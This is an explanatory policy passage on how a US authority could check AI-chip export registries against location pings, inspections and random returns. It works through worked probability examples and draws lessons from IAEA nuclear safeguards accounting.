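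For the 60 chips near another landmark, the registry entry is almost certainly wrong. The owner may have moved them and not yet filed, or typed the wrong address, or a repaired chip may have gone back into service elsewhere. The suspicious explanations are an unreported sale and a move made without a required licence. Investigators should first confirm the landmark's position, since Alpay and Alpay found a landmark whose recorded location was wrong, and then ask the owner for shipping papers. These chips are not necessarily the most likely to be smuggled, because a smuggler has little reason to let a chip respond from a place that shows the filing is false.

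The 40 undeclared chips could be a recent purchase, spares on loan or old stock from before the registry began. A mistyped serial number would also make a chip appear undeclared and create an entry for a chip that isn't there, so it makes sense to compare the undeclared chips with the declared chips that didn't respond before calling anybody. More worryingly, the data centre may have bought the chips from a smuggler, or a smuggler may be keeping them there on the way to China. If the manufacturer enrolled the chips at the factory, the registry will show the last owner who filed a report, and investigators can start there.

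Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 restricted B300 chips in the company's network through an Nvidia monitoring tool that data centres sometimes leave open to outsiders. Lava couldn't establish where the chips physically were or how China Telecom had got them.

### Late paperwork

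A landmark server receives a chip's response within milliseconds, but an ownership-transfer report can take weeks. In the meantime, honest owners' chips will appear to be in the wrong place.

Suppose owners in the fleet move 90 chips a month to another city and report each move ten days later on average. On any given day, about 30 chips (90 × 10/30) will be away from their site on file, which could account for half of the 60 chips near another landmark. New purchases would likewise show up as undeclared until their owners report them. Halving the reporting delay would halve these false mismatches.

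The authority could allow a grace period before following up on a mismatch. If nearly all honest owners file within 30 days, a 30-day grace period would clear most false mismatches without any phone calls. But smugglers would get the same 30 days, which may be long enough for a shell company to sell its chips and close. The filing deadline also limits how short the grace period can be. Under BIS's new monthly reporting, a sale on the second of the month can lawfully go unreported for about four weeks. If transfer reports had a similar deadline, BIS couldn't follow up much sooner without contacting people who had done nothing wrong.

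The registry could soften the trade-off by setting the grace period according to the evidence. A chip that has clearly moved from Johor to Kuala Lumpur can have a month's grace, but one that might be in China should have none. Owners could also declare a move before making it, and the registry could list the chips as in transit for, say, two weeks. A smuggler could abuse that status too, but only for those two weeks.

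The registry should store the date of each filing as well as the date of the move. Suppose the Johor firm moves its server to Bangkok on the 5th, a location check finds the chips there on the 12th, and the firm files its report on the 20th. The report explains the mismatch, but BIS may want to know whether the firm filed before or after somebody asked about it. The firm would also generally have needed a licence to send the server to Thailand, and a late report doesn't excuse the lack of one.

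### What a match proves

If a chip's declared site and attested location don't match, something is wrong with one of the records. A match shows only that the two records are consistent with each other.

A match between the declared site and the attested location is no evidence that the named owner is the real one, because a front company that keeps its chips in Johor will produce matches as often as an honest company that does the same. The likelihood ratio is one, so an investigator who thought there was a 10% chance that the Johor firm was a front should still put the chance at 10% after a year of perfect matches.

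CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* describes RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose. RiCloud AI is on Nvidia's list of preferred partners, and Nvidia counts its purchases as American sales. Its parent is Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, which CBS News identifies as Chinese. An entry for RiCloud AI in San Jose would match a fast reply from San Jose and name the owner correctly, but it would show the parent only if the form required it. CBS News also found that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in South-East Asia. A transfer report would probably cover the sales but not the leases, because a lease doesn't change the owner.

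A match also doesn't show who uses the chips. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that two-fifths of China's AI computing power comes through the cloud loophole, the renting of chips in other countries. All of those chips could have accurate registry entries and respond to location checks on time.

### Sending an inspector

An inspection can settle some questions that timing can't, such as which building a server is in and whether a reply came from the right chip. It also lets BIS talk to the people who run the site.

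Avellar and Grunewald describe how a visit would work. Beforehand, the company sends its export licence, end-use statement, list of serial numbers, rack map and delivery records, and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors check the staff's credentials, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list, look for tampered labels and test that the equipment works. These last checks matter because smugglers have allegedly shown inspectors replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first, then having a running chip sign a message, which is slower but harder to fake.

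Inspectors need a registry for most of this, but not all of it. If they know that a company has received roughly 5,000 chips and find a building with room for 500, they have good reason to investigate even without serial numbers.

A cheaper option is a video walkthrough, in which an employee films the data centre while an auditor gives directions. The auditor can ask for a particular rack to be opened, or have the employee hold up a code to show that the video is live. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method "medium", partly because software can now generate convincing fake video in real time. A walkthrough might be enough to clear up a wrong address, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a firm was smuggling chips.

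### How many chips to check

Nobody could inspect all 10,000 chips regularly, but a fairly small random sample can show whether many are missing. If a fraction *f* of the chips are missing and inspectors pick *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, each random pick has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance that all *n* picks do is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 5% of the chips missing, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The size of the fleet hardly changes the sample needed, and a fleet of 100,000 chips with 5% missing would also need a sample of 59.

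What matters much more is how many chips are missing.

| Share missing | Missing chips in a fleet of 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 |

The formula slightly overstates the sample size needed when the sample is a large part of the fleet. The exact figure for the last row is about 2,600. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases had found diversion of less than half of one percent. Even if that were true of the whole market, an inspector would need a sample of about 600 to be reasonably sure of finding any diverted chips.

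A random sample is a poor way to find one particular server. If the only missing chips in the fleet were the eight from Johor, a sample of 59 would have less than a 5% chance of including one. Sampling every month for a year would raise the chance to about 43%. The location checks are better at flagging individual chips, and the random sample is mainly useful for showing whether those checks are missing something on a large scale.

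The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a missing chip. If they mistook replicas for real chips half the time, a sample of 59 would have a 78% chance of catching a missing chip in the first row, not 95%. The sample also has to be random across the whole fleet. Checking 59 chips in one building is much easier than visiting dozens of buildings, but it reveals little about the others.

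### The cost of pings and inspections

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the cost of ping-based verification with that of physical inspections. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, about the results.

The researchers first judged five kinds of method by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods were physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, including GPS and pings. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

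The result makes sense because each inspection requires staff time and travel, while one landmark can challenge any number of chips. Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate for a network of landmarks is $12.5 million a year, which would be $12.50 per chip if the network checked a million chips. That doesn't include following up on failed checks, which would be much of the work.

The 10 million scenarios cover only the possibilities that the researchers included. If smugglers learned to copy keys cheaply, pings might find almost no smuggled chips, however much was spent on them, and even an expensive inspection would be better value. None of the scenarios can have combined ineffective pings with effective inspections. Feldgoise himself says that ping-based verification has serious limitations and nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

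CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections. This suits the invented fleet well because pings would leave only a few hundred questions about its 10,000 chips. Phone calls and repeated challenges would answer most of those, and inspectors could visit the few remaining sites.

### Asking for the chip back

Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, owners of randomly sampled chips would have 24 to 48 hours to get them to inspectors at a nearby embassy or other American office. Owners might have to use a courier such as FedEx or DHL, which would make it harder to ship a chip from somewhere it shouldn't be. A late or missing chip, or one with signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation or a visit.

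This would solve the problem of sampling across many buildings, because BIS could sample 59 chips in 59 data centres without travelling to any of them. But BIS could draw the sample only from a registry of owners, so it would never include unregistered chips.

Avellar and Grunewald expect returns to add only a small fraction to the number of chips that data centres already swap out, but that depends on the size of the fleet. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, a fleet of 10,000 chips has about 45 replacements a year, so one sample of 59 would more than double the work. For a fleet of a million chips, the same sample would add little. They also suggest that BIS could lend owners a chip from a reserve while theirs was away. To limit the cost to embassies, BIS could start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A former American official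 interviewed by ChinaTalk said those three countries were among the world's five largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies.

Avellar and Grunewald rate random returns "high" for effectiveness, but Tavenner reports CSET's view that mail-in inspections fall short on security. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner could put the right serial number on a different chip, or send a replica. The embassy could guard against this by having the chip sign a message, but it would need a suitable server because an H100 can't run on its own. A smuggler might also fly a single chip back from Shenzhen within 48 hours. Recovering several at once from a buyer who had paid for them would be much harder, so BIS would do better to ask an owner it suspects for five chips than for one.

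### Who gets to compare the records

Reconciliation needs somebody who can see both the declared sites and the replies, and under current plans it isn't clear who that would be.

CAIS Action Fund expects companies to keep the location data to themselves unless they find credible evidence of diversion or tampering. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original 2025 bill would also have made exporters report evidence of unauthorised use.

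A company with only the replies could tell when a chip might be in China, but a chip that replied from Bangkok would look normal unless the company knew that its declared site was in Johor. The company could therefore fail to report most of the 60 chips near another landmark, as well as the 40 undeclared ones.

BIS could give Nvidia the declared sites, without the owners' names, and let Nvidia do the comparison. Nvidia already knows much of this about its direct customers. But Nvidia would then decide which of its own sales to report, and CAIS Action Fund itself quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable.

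The opposite arrangement would give BIS all the replies, which might alarm foreign customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose a compromise in which BIS periodically asks exporters or owners to run the check. They also suggest accredited outside auditors for many of their other methods. An auditor could compare the two records here and pass on only the mismatches. No accreditation system for such auditors exists yet.

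BIS needs little data. For each chip, it could send the landmark operator a declared site and a date and get back one of the results in the table, without any times or distances. The operator would also have to list any keys that had replied but weren't in BIS's request, or undeclared chips would stay hidden. BIS would still have to trust the operator's answers, so it would want the right to see the original signed replies and timings for a random sample of chips, including some that the operator had reported as consistent.

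## What it means when a chip stops answering

A smuggler can't make a chip in Shenzhen reply to a Singapore landmark faster than light, but can easily stop it from replying. Alpay and Alpay point out that whoever controls the machine can cut the power, refuse to run the check or avoid the servers it needs to reach. A location check is therefore only as effective as the rule for handling chips that don't answer.

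IAPS describes a similar check for mobile phones. Each phone sends its identification number when it joins a network, and the network rejects phones reported stolen. A phone that avoids this check can't connect, so it is of little use. But an AI chip works just as well without contacting a landmark, so its owner loses nothing by blocking the location check unless somebody imposes a penalty.

### Reasons for silence

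A chip that is switched off, in storage or disconnected from the internet can't report its location, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) notes. Honest owners have ordinary reasons for all three.

| Cause | What happens next | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Network outage | Replies resume, usually within hours or days | Other companies' chips in the building stopped replying too |
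| Shutdown | Replies resume when the machines restart | The building used less electricity |
| Storage | The chip replies once somebody installs it | A visit to the warehouse |
| Repair | The chip comes back, or a replacement does | The manufacturer's records |
| Failure | The chip never replies again | The dead chip, or the manufacturer's receipt for it |
| Retirement | The chip never replies again | The old chip, or a recycler's receipt |
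| Isolated network | The chip works but can't reply | An audit on site |
| Resale | The chip replies once the new owner installs it | A transfer report that the buyer has confirmed |
| Diversion | The chip may never reply again | The recovered chip, or records of the shipment |

A chip that is running normally can also stop answering because the software that reports on it has stopped. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence relies on a program installed on each server to send readings to Nvidia's cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). If an engineer reinstalled a server's operating system and forgot that program, all eight of the server's chips would stop reporting.

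### How often chips fail

Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45% a year from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. This rate counts only hardware and memory failures. It is rough because it is based on about five replaced chips a year, and companies that train large AI models may work their chips harder.

If each of the invented fleet's 45 or so replacements a year took a month, about four chips would be missing at any time. That is too few to explain the fleet's 400 silent chips, so most of the chips that are silent for innocent reasons would need another explanation. But if nobody removes dead chips from the registry, they accumulate, and after five years it would list more than 200 of them.

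Figures for interrupted jobs would be a poor substitute for chip replacement rates. Training a large model can require thousands of chips to work together, and a fault in one may stop the whole job. After a restart, the same chip may work normally and miss at most one location check. However, a broken power supply or network card can cut off eight healthy chips without adding to the count of failed chips.

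The useful figures for location checks are how often a chip can't sign a challenge or send its reply, for any reason, and how long the problem lasts. Nvidia presumably has some of this data already, because it can see when Fleet Intelligence stops receiving a chip's readings.

### The odds for one silent chip

Suppose smugglers have diverted 2% of a fleet of 10,000 chips, and that 95% of the diverted chips and 5% of the others are silent. (These percentages are invented.) Then 190 of the 200 diverted chips are silent, as are 490 of the 9,800 others. The probability that a silent chip has been diverted is therefore 190 out of 680, or 28%.

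Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(diverted | silent) = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.28

A silent chip is 14 times as likely to be diverted as a chip picked at random, but it is still probably innocent.

The probability that a silent chip has been diverted depends heavily on how common smuggling is. If smugglers had diverted 5% of the fleet, the probability would be 50%. If they had diverted 0.5%, Nvidia's upper limit for the diversion found in recent court cases, it would be 9%. However, Nvidia has an interest in a low figure, and court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors know about.

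### What filings add

Filings can reduce the number of silent chips BIS has to ask about. Suppose honest owners file a true explanation, such as a repair or storage notice, for four fifths of their silent chips, and smugglers file nothing. That leaves 98 of the honest owners' chips unexplained, along with all 190 diverted chips. BIS then has 288 chips to ask about instead of 680, and the probability that any one of them is diverted rises to 66%.

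Smugglers would probably learn to file explanations too. If they did so for half of their silent chips, the probability that an unexplained chip had been diverted would fall to 49%. An explained chip would still have a 20% chance of having been diverted.

| Filings | Group | Silent chips | Diverted | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 680 | 190 | 28% |
| Only honest owners file | Unexplained | 288 | 190 | 66% |
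| Only honest owners file | Explained | 392 | 0 | 0% |
| Smugglers explain half of their silent chips | Unexplained | 193 | 95 | 49% |
| Smugglers explain half of their silent chips | Explained | 487 | 95 | 20% |
| The same, but checks expose 80% of false explanations | Unexplained or disproved | 269 | 171 | 64% |
| The same, but checks expose 80% of false explanations | Explained | 411 | 19 | 5% |

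An unchecked explanation is weak evidence that a silent chip wasn't diverted. In this example, it lowers the probability of diversion from 28% to 20%, and only because smugglers explain their silent chips less often than honest owners do. If smugglers explained four fifths of theirs, as honest owners do, the probability would be 28% with or without an explanation, and the filings wouldn't help investigators decide which chips to investigate.

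BIS should therefore ask for explanations it can check with someone other than the owner. Nvidia can confirm that it received a failed chip, and an inspector can visit a warehouse. The last two rows of the table show the results if such checks expose 80% of the false explanations and reject none of the true ones. BIS could then leave most explained chips alone, but it would still miss 19 diverted ones.

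BIS might sometimes discover by accident that an owner's explanation is false. The monitoring tools through which Lava found the B300s on Chinese internet addresses also exposed each chip's unique identifier, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). With a registry that included those identifiers, BIS could check whether any of the chips were supposed to be in storage in Malaysia. Lava warns that a proxy can make a machine appear to be in China when it isn't, but the owner would still have to explain why a chip supposedly in storage was running.

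### Patterns across a buyer's chips

One silent chip is almost no evidence of wrongdoing by a large buyer. If 5% of chips go silent for innocent reasons, an honest company with 1,000 chips will have about 50 silent ones. If 900 of them stopped replying in the same week, separate chip failures couldn't plausibly explain it, though a power cut could.

Chips that share a server or a cable can all go silent for the same reason, so eight silent chips in one server may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. If one buyer's chips stop replying in three buildings while other companies' chips nearby keep replying, a general outage is unlikely, but the buyer may have made the same software mistake in all three places.

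A server that goes silent three weeks after delivery is more suspicious than one that goes silent after five years, when its owner may be replacing it. An honest buyer who has just paid a lot for new chips wants to use them, while a front company has good reason to ship them on before an inspector visits.

IAPS lists as suspicious any chip that has never reported a location or has stopped reporting. A chip diverted in transit would never have answered. El Español reports that American authorities arrested a man on 1 October 2026 who is accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. At the price per server in the March 2026 case, that would be about 1,300 servers. If the accusation is true and the manufacturer had enrolled the servers' chips, a registry could have shown thousands of chips that were due in Malaysia and Singapore and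 had never answered a landmark.

Honest buyers also have chips that have never answered, because a new data centre can wait months for power. BIS could require a first reply within, say, 60 days of delivery, unless the owner had filed a storage notice with an address. If a chip weren't enrolled at the factory, BIS might not know to expect a reply from it.

A careful smuggler could try to keep its share of unresponsive chips normal. A working cloud company used as a front could keep 950 of its 1,000 chips running and smuggle 50 without looking unusual. Repeating this every year would be harder, because most chips that go silent for innocent reasons eventually reply, come back from repair or end up with the manufacturer, while smuggled ones would stay on the list of unresponsive chips.

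### What the authority can do

Asking the owner for an explanation is the easiest response. BIS could send one request for a whole group of chips, and many honest owners would only have to reconnect a server.

A deadline makes the request more useful, because a shell company that has already closed won't meet it. Waiting also helps distinguish diverted chips from those that are silent for innocent reasons. If half of the latter in the example started answering again within two weeks, the probability of diversion for the chips still silent would rise from 28% to 44%, even without filings. But two weeks may be enough for a smuggler to move the chips out of reach. AI Frontiers argues that even an insecure location check could help BIS act faster by giving it an early signal, and a long grace period would lose some of that advantage.

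An inspection can show whether the chips are at the declared site, even if it doesn't reveal where they have gone. CSET prefers to combine pings with a small number of physical inspections, which would suit this stage. The 193 unexplained chips in the example might be in about 24 servers across a handful of buildings, and inspectors could start with recent deliveries.

If the owner refuses an inspection or misses the deadline, the next step could be a hold on further sales. Existing BIS guidance partly supports this. Avellar and Grunewald explain that warning signs in a transaction oblige an exporter to make inquiries, and that the exporter can't avoid this duty by deliberately staying ignorant. BIS could say that a large group of chips that have stopped responding counts as a warning sign, so Nvidia or a distributor would have to ask about them before selling the buyer more chips.

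A hold would hurt a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but BIS could lift it quickly after a mistake. It would do less to a firm that wanted only one shipment. IAPS places international shell companies among the adversaries who want to avoid getting caught. That is probably right while they are still buying, but a ban on future orders would do little to deter a shell company that plans to close after one.

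IAPS also discusses disabling a chip whose location nobody can verify, or slowing its connections to other chips until the owner explains why. This would reduce the value of a smuggled chip, but an honest company could lose a working data centre because of a damaged cable. CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the text it quotes only rules out reading the Act as requiring them.

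The harshest response short of disabling the chips is to presume diversion and make the owner prove otherwise. If BIS did this for every silent chip in the example, it would be wrong for 490 of the 680. Even if it presumed diversion only for unexplained chips, it would be wrong roughly half the time once smugglers started filing false explanations. The presumption would be easier to defend after the owner had missed a deadline and turned away an inspector, since most honest owners would have cleared themselves by then.

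Nvidia hasn't said which of these steps it would take against the overseas cloud providers that must run Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will inspect customers' sites after delivery but that the company hasn't disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. If providers can stop the software without consequences, honest ones may not hurry to fix faults, and a larger share of chips will be silent for innocent reasons.

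### Data centres without an internet connection

Penalizing owners when their chips stop responding would be particularly unfair to those who deliberately keep their machines offline. They may be protecting secret research or a customer's data, and a connection to a landmark could give hackers a way in. If BIS presumed that unresponsive chips had been diverted, it would treat some of the most security-conscious owners as smugglers.

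CAIS Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act allows periodic on-site audits instead, which would protect air-gapped data centres (ones with no connection to outside networks). An auditor could bring a computer, connect it to the isolated network and have a sample of chips sign fresh messages. The signatures would prove the chips' identities without any contact outside the building, and the auditor would already know where the chips were.

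The main drawback is the time between visits. With one audit a year, an owner could ship its chips to China the day after the auditor left and have almost a year before the next visit. A smuggler might even falsely claim that a site was isolated to get an annual visit instead of weekly pings. The authority could make this harder by requiring owners to declare an isolated site before any chips arrived, auditing it soon after delivery and choosing later audit dates at random. It could also ask owners to send in randomly chosen chips by courier, although some would object to letting equipment leave a secure building.

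Good audits would also make silence at other sites stronger evidence of diversion. If 200 of the 490 innocent silent chips in the example were at isolated sites that auditors had checked, BIS could take them off the list. The probability that a remaining silent chip was diverted would rise from 28% to 40%, before any other owner had filed an explanation.

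## Nuclear safeguards as a model for checking declarations

Nuclear inspectors have been checking owners' declarations since 1962. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries aren't using civilian nuclear material to make weapons, and it calls this work safeguards. The IAEA also uses the word "diversion", by which it means taking material out of peaceful use.

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise to accept safeguards, and each then signs an agreement with the IAEA. The model text for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*. Under it, a country accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, including activities it controls abroad.

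### Reports from both ends

According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), each nuclear plant keeps its own ledger, and a national or regional authority turns the ledgers into reports for the IAEA. The first report lists all of the country's nuclear material and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect. Every plant contains one or more material balance areas, where all nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays can be measured.

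When nuclear material enters or leaves an area, the country files an inventory change report that identifies each batch, the date, and the sending and receiving areas. It resembles a transfer report but records changes of location instead of ownership. The report is due within 30 days after the end of the month in which the material moved, so a movement on the second of the month can go unreported for nearly two months. BIS's new monthly reports allow about half that delay.

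A shipment between two areas produces a report at each end. The IAEA matches the two reports, within countries and across borders, and twice a year it sends its member states the results and asks about anything that doesn't match. If the shipper of a drum of uranium oxide reports 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, the missing 5 kg goes into the accounts as a "shipper/receiver difference". A chip registry that waited for the buyer to confirm each sale would find a shipment reported by only one side sooner than the IAEA does with its twice-yearly statements.

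Plant operators also take stock, usually once a year. They measure all the nuclear material in the area, and the country reports the totals within 30 days, with a list of every batch. Inspectors visit during the stocktake or soon afterwards to check it.

### Fifty missing chips

The stocktake lets the IAEA compare what a plant should have with what it does have. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the formula, which in words is:

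unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia starts the year with 10,000 AI chips, receives 1,200 and ships out 300. At the end of the year, inspectors count 10,850. (These numbers are invented.) The balance is:

10,000 + 1,200 − 300 − 10,850 = 50

The company should have 10,900 chips, so 50 are unaccounted for.

An inspector who only counted the chips would find 10,850 and no sign of a problem. An official who only read the company's reports would think it had 10,900. The loss of 50 chips shows up only when somebody compares the two figures, so improving one doesn't remove the need for the other. Location checks have the same limitation as counting. If 10,850 chips reply to their landmarks on time, BIS still needs the filings to know that there should have been 50 more.

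The formula doesn't show why the 50 chips are missing. Someone might have recorded a delivery in the books on 30 December, before anybody unpacked it. Failed chips might have gone back to Nvidia without a report, or an employee might have sold the chips. The formula also doesn't show which chips are missing, so the stocktake should list serial numbers.

The owner can also falsify the figures that go into the formula. The IAEA's list of ways to hide a diversion includes overstating shipments and understating receipts. In the second column below, the company has invented a shipment of 50 chips to a buyer in Bangkok. The third column shows the year after the original loss.

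| | Honest reports | Invented shipment | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,850 |
| Receipts | 1,200 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Removals | 300 | 350 | 400 |
| Expected closing stock | 10,900 | 10,850 | 11,050 |
| Chips counted | 10,850 | 10,850 | 11,050 |
| Unaccounted for | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The invented shipment makes the accounts balance. Another stocktake at the same company wouldn't expose it, but the lack of a matching report from Bangkok would.

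In the third column, the 50 chips no longer appear in the accounts, because each year's closing stock becomes the next year's opening stock. To keep track of old losses, safeguards accountants can add up the unexplained differences over several periods. If a company lost 50 chips every year, always with a plausible excuse, the running total would be 250 after five years.

### Why a plutonium plant doesn't balance

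The IAEA expects a balance of exactly zero when the material consists of separate, identifiable items, such as fuel assemblies in a store. Any other result means something is wrong, perhaps only in the bookkeeping, and somebody should investigate. Chips are also separate, identifiable items, so their balance should be zero too.

Many nuclear plants, however, handle powders, liquids and gases. Operators weigh the material or measure its volume, then test samples to find out how much uranium or plutonium it contains, and every measurement has some error. Some material also stays in pipes and filters, where operators mostly have to estimate the amount. Because of these errors and estimates, the balance would be exactly zero only by coincidence.

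The IAEA publishes the error it expects at each type of plant, as a standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store. If a reprocessing plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between stocktakes, a 1% error is 8 kg, which the IAEA assumes could be enough for a bomb.

The cloud company's 50 missing chips are about 0.46% of the 10,900 it should have. A difference of that size would be well within the expected measurement error at a plutonium reprocessing plant, but counting chips involves no measurement error. People do mistype serial numbers, file late and mistake replicas for real chips, but someone can find and correct these mistakes, so BIS should keep asking until it has an explanation for all 50.

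### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

Inspectors can't stay at every plant all year, so the IAEA uses seals and cameras to preserve what they learned on their last visit. If a container and its seal are both intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. The simplest seals are loops of wire or fibre-optic cable with a number and a unique pattern on the seal's body. Others have a battery-powered circuit that monitors the loop, records each opening and protects the data cryptographically.

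A broken seal doesn't prove that material is missing, because somebody may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. Inspectors check by measuring the material. BIS could likewise treat a chip that stops responding as a reason to inspect. Some IAEA instruments also send regular data on their own condition, so the agency can discover faults or tampering early.

Electronic seals could be useful for chips in storage, which can't respond to a landmark server. If a reseller in Penang had 200 boxed servers, an inspector could count them once and seal the storeroom. Seals would be less practical in a working data centre, where engineers need to access the machines.

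The IAEA's Near Real Time System is also a close equivalent to reconciliation. A plant operator declares an event, such as loading spent fuel into a canister, and the IAEA's instruments record what happened. Software then compares the declaration with the record. If they match, the operator gets a notification and can weld the canister shut, after which checking the contents would be much harder. BIS could similarly withhold a buyer's next shipment until the chips in the last one had replied from their declared site.

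For routine inspections, the IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. It can make some visits with no notice. Operators at some plants also put daily records into a secure electronic mailbox, so inspectors who arrive at short notice can check the plant against figures the operator has already submitted.

Surprise visits help prevent borrowing, in which one plant lends material to another so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA can also inspect both plants at about the same time. Borrowing would be harder with chips than with nuclear material if inspectors had each chip sign a message, because the signature would identify a borrowed chip as belonging to the other site. The IAEA's list of ways to hide a diversion also includes dummy fuel assemblies, the nuclear equivalent of the replica servers in the Super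 Micro case.

How often the IAEA needs to check depends partly on how long it would take to turn diverted material into metal parts for a bomb. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. A smuggled AI chip needs no conversion and is usable as soon as someone installs it. A yearly inventory would therefore be far too slow on its own, which is a good argument for adding frequent location checks.

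BIS would also have to decide how large a loss it was trying to detect. The IAEA plans its inspections around "significant quantities", such as 8 kg of plutonium. Eight H100s are too few to train a leading AI model, but several thousand might be enough. The threshold BIS chose would determine how many chips its inspectors had to sample.

### What Iraq hadn't declared

After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the IAEA had been checking the country's declared nuclear material without finding any diversion. These checks missed the secret programme because Iraq hadn't declared it, and a material balance can only show that material is missing if it was recorded in the opening stock or the receipts.

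Limits on inspectors' access made the problem worse. In routine inspections, they could visit only agreed points within declared plants and look at the records. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason and had to consult the country first.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which aimed to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it led to the Model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that countries can choose to accept. A country with a protocol must declare much more, including its nuclear research, its uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites and its exports of specialised equipment.

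Inspectors can also visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. During an inspection, they can ask to see another building at the same site with two hours' notice. They can wipe surfaces with a clean cloth, and a laboratory can identify from microscopic particles what material people have handled there. The country can protect commercial secrets during a visit, as long as the IAEA can still answer its question. The protocol doesn't allow the IAEA to check all the extra information "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors have to choose where to go.

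The IAEA later developed the state-level approach, in which analysts work out each country's plausible routes to bomb material and plan inspections to cover them. They compare the country's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments. The approach gives the IAEA no new legal powers, but it helps inspectors concentrate on the most important places.

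These reforms still don't cover every country. The IAEA reports that 182 countries had comprehensive agreements in 2024, and that 137 of them also had additional protocols. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 countries. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. By June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 countries with protocols, including a few without comprehensive agreements.

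A chip registry would have the same weakness if BIS checked only the sites that owners declared. A company could keep perfect records for its data centre in Johor while a sister company ran smuggled chips somewhere else. BIS would need information from outside the filings to find those chips. Some of it already exists, including the trade records that C4ADS used and the power consumption data that Malaysia wants its data centres to disclose.

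BIS has one advantage over the IAEA, which is that smugglers can't make their own H100s the way a country can mine its own uranium. Nvidia knows how many it has sold, so the initial count can come from the manufacturer rather than from the owner under suspicion. Every chip that entered the registry should have a recorded owner.

### Private owners and no treaty

The basic method transfers well to chips. BIS could compare records from separate sources, sample what it can't check in full, and follow up on whatever doesn't match. The IAEA's rules for following up on discrepancies are also useful. A discrepancy can be a conflict between the plant's records, the country's reports, what inspectors saw, and what seals and cameras show. If nobody can find an innocent explanation, the IAEA may conclude that material is missing.

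The IAEA also treats its own inability to meet a safeguards objective as a possible anomaly, "regardless of the reason". The same rule would be sensible for chips that don't respond to location checks. BIS could list a data centre as unverified without accusing its owner of smuggling, and a good excuse alone wouldn't be enough to remove it from the list.

BIS has a much weaker legal basis for inspections, though. A country that signs a safeguards agreement has agreed to let inspectors in, and refusing them access may itself count as an anomaly. A data-centre company in Malaysia hasn't signed anything similar with the United States. BIS can threaten to cut off the company's supply of chips, but that doesn't give inspectors a right to enter. The IAEA also works through national authorities with legal power over the plants. BIS has no such partner in most countries, although Malaysia's disclosure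 plan could be a first step towards one.

The IAEA mainly checks whether a country has kept its promise, which it can do without knowing which company owned any missing material. BIS needs to know the company, so even a perfect copy of nuclear accounting wouldn't be enough for export controls.

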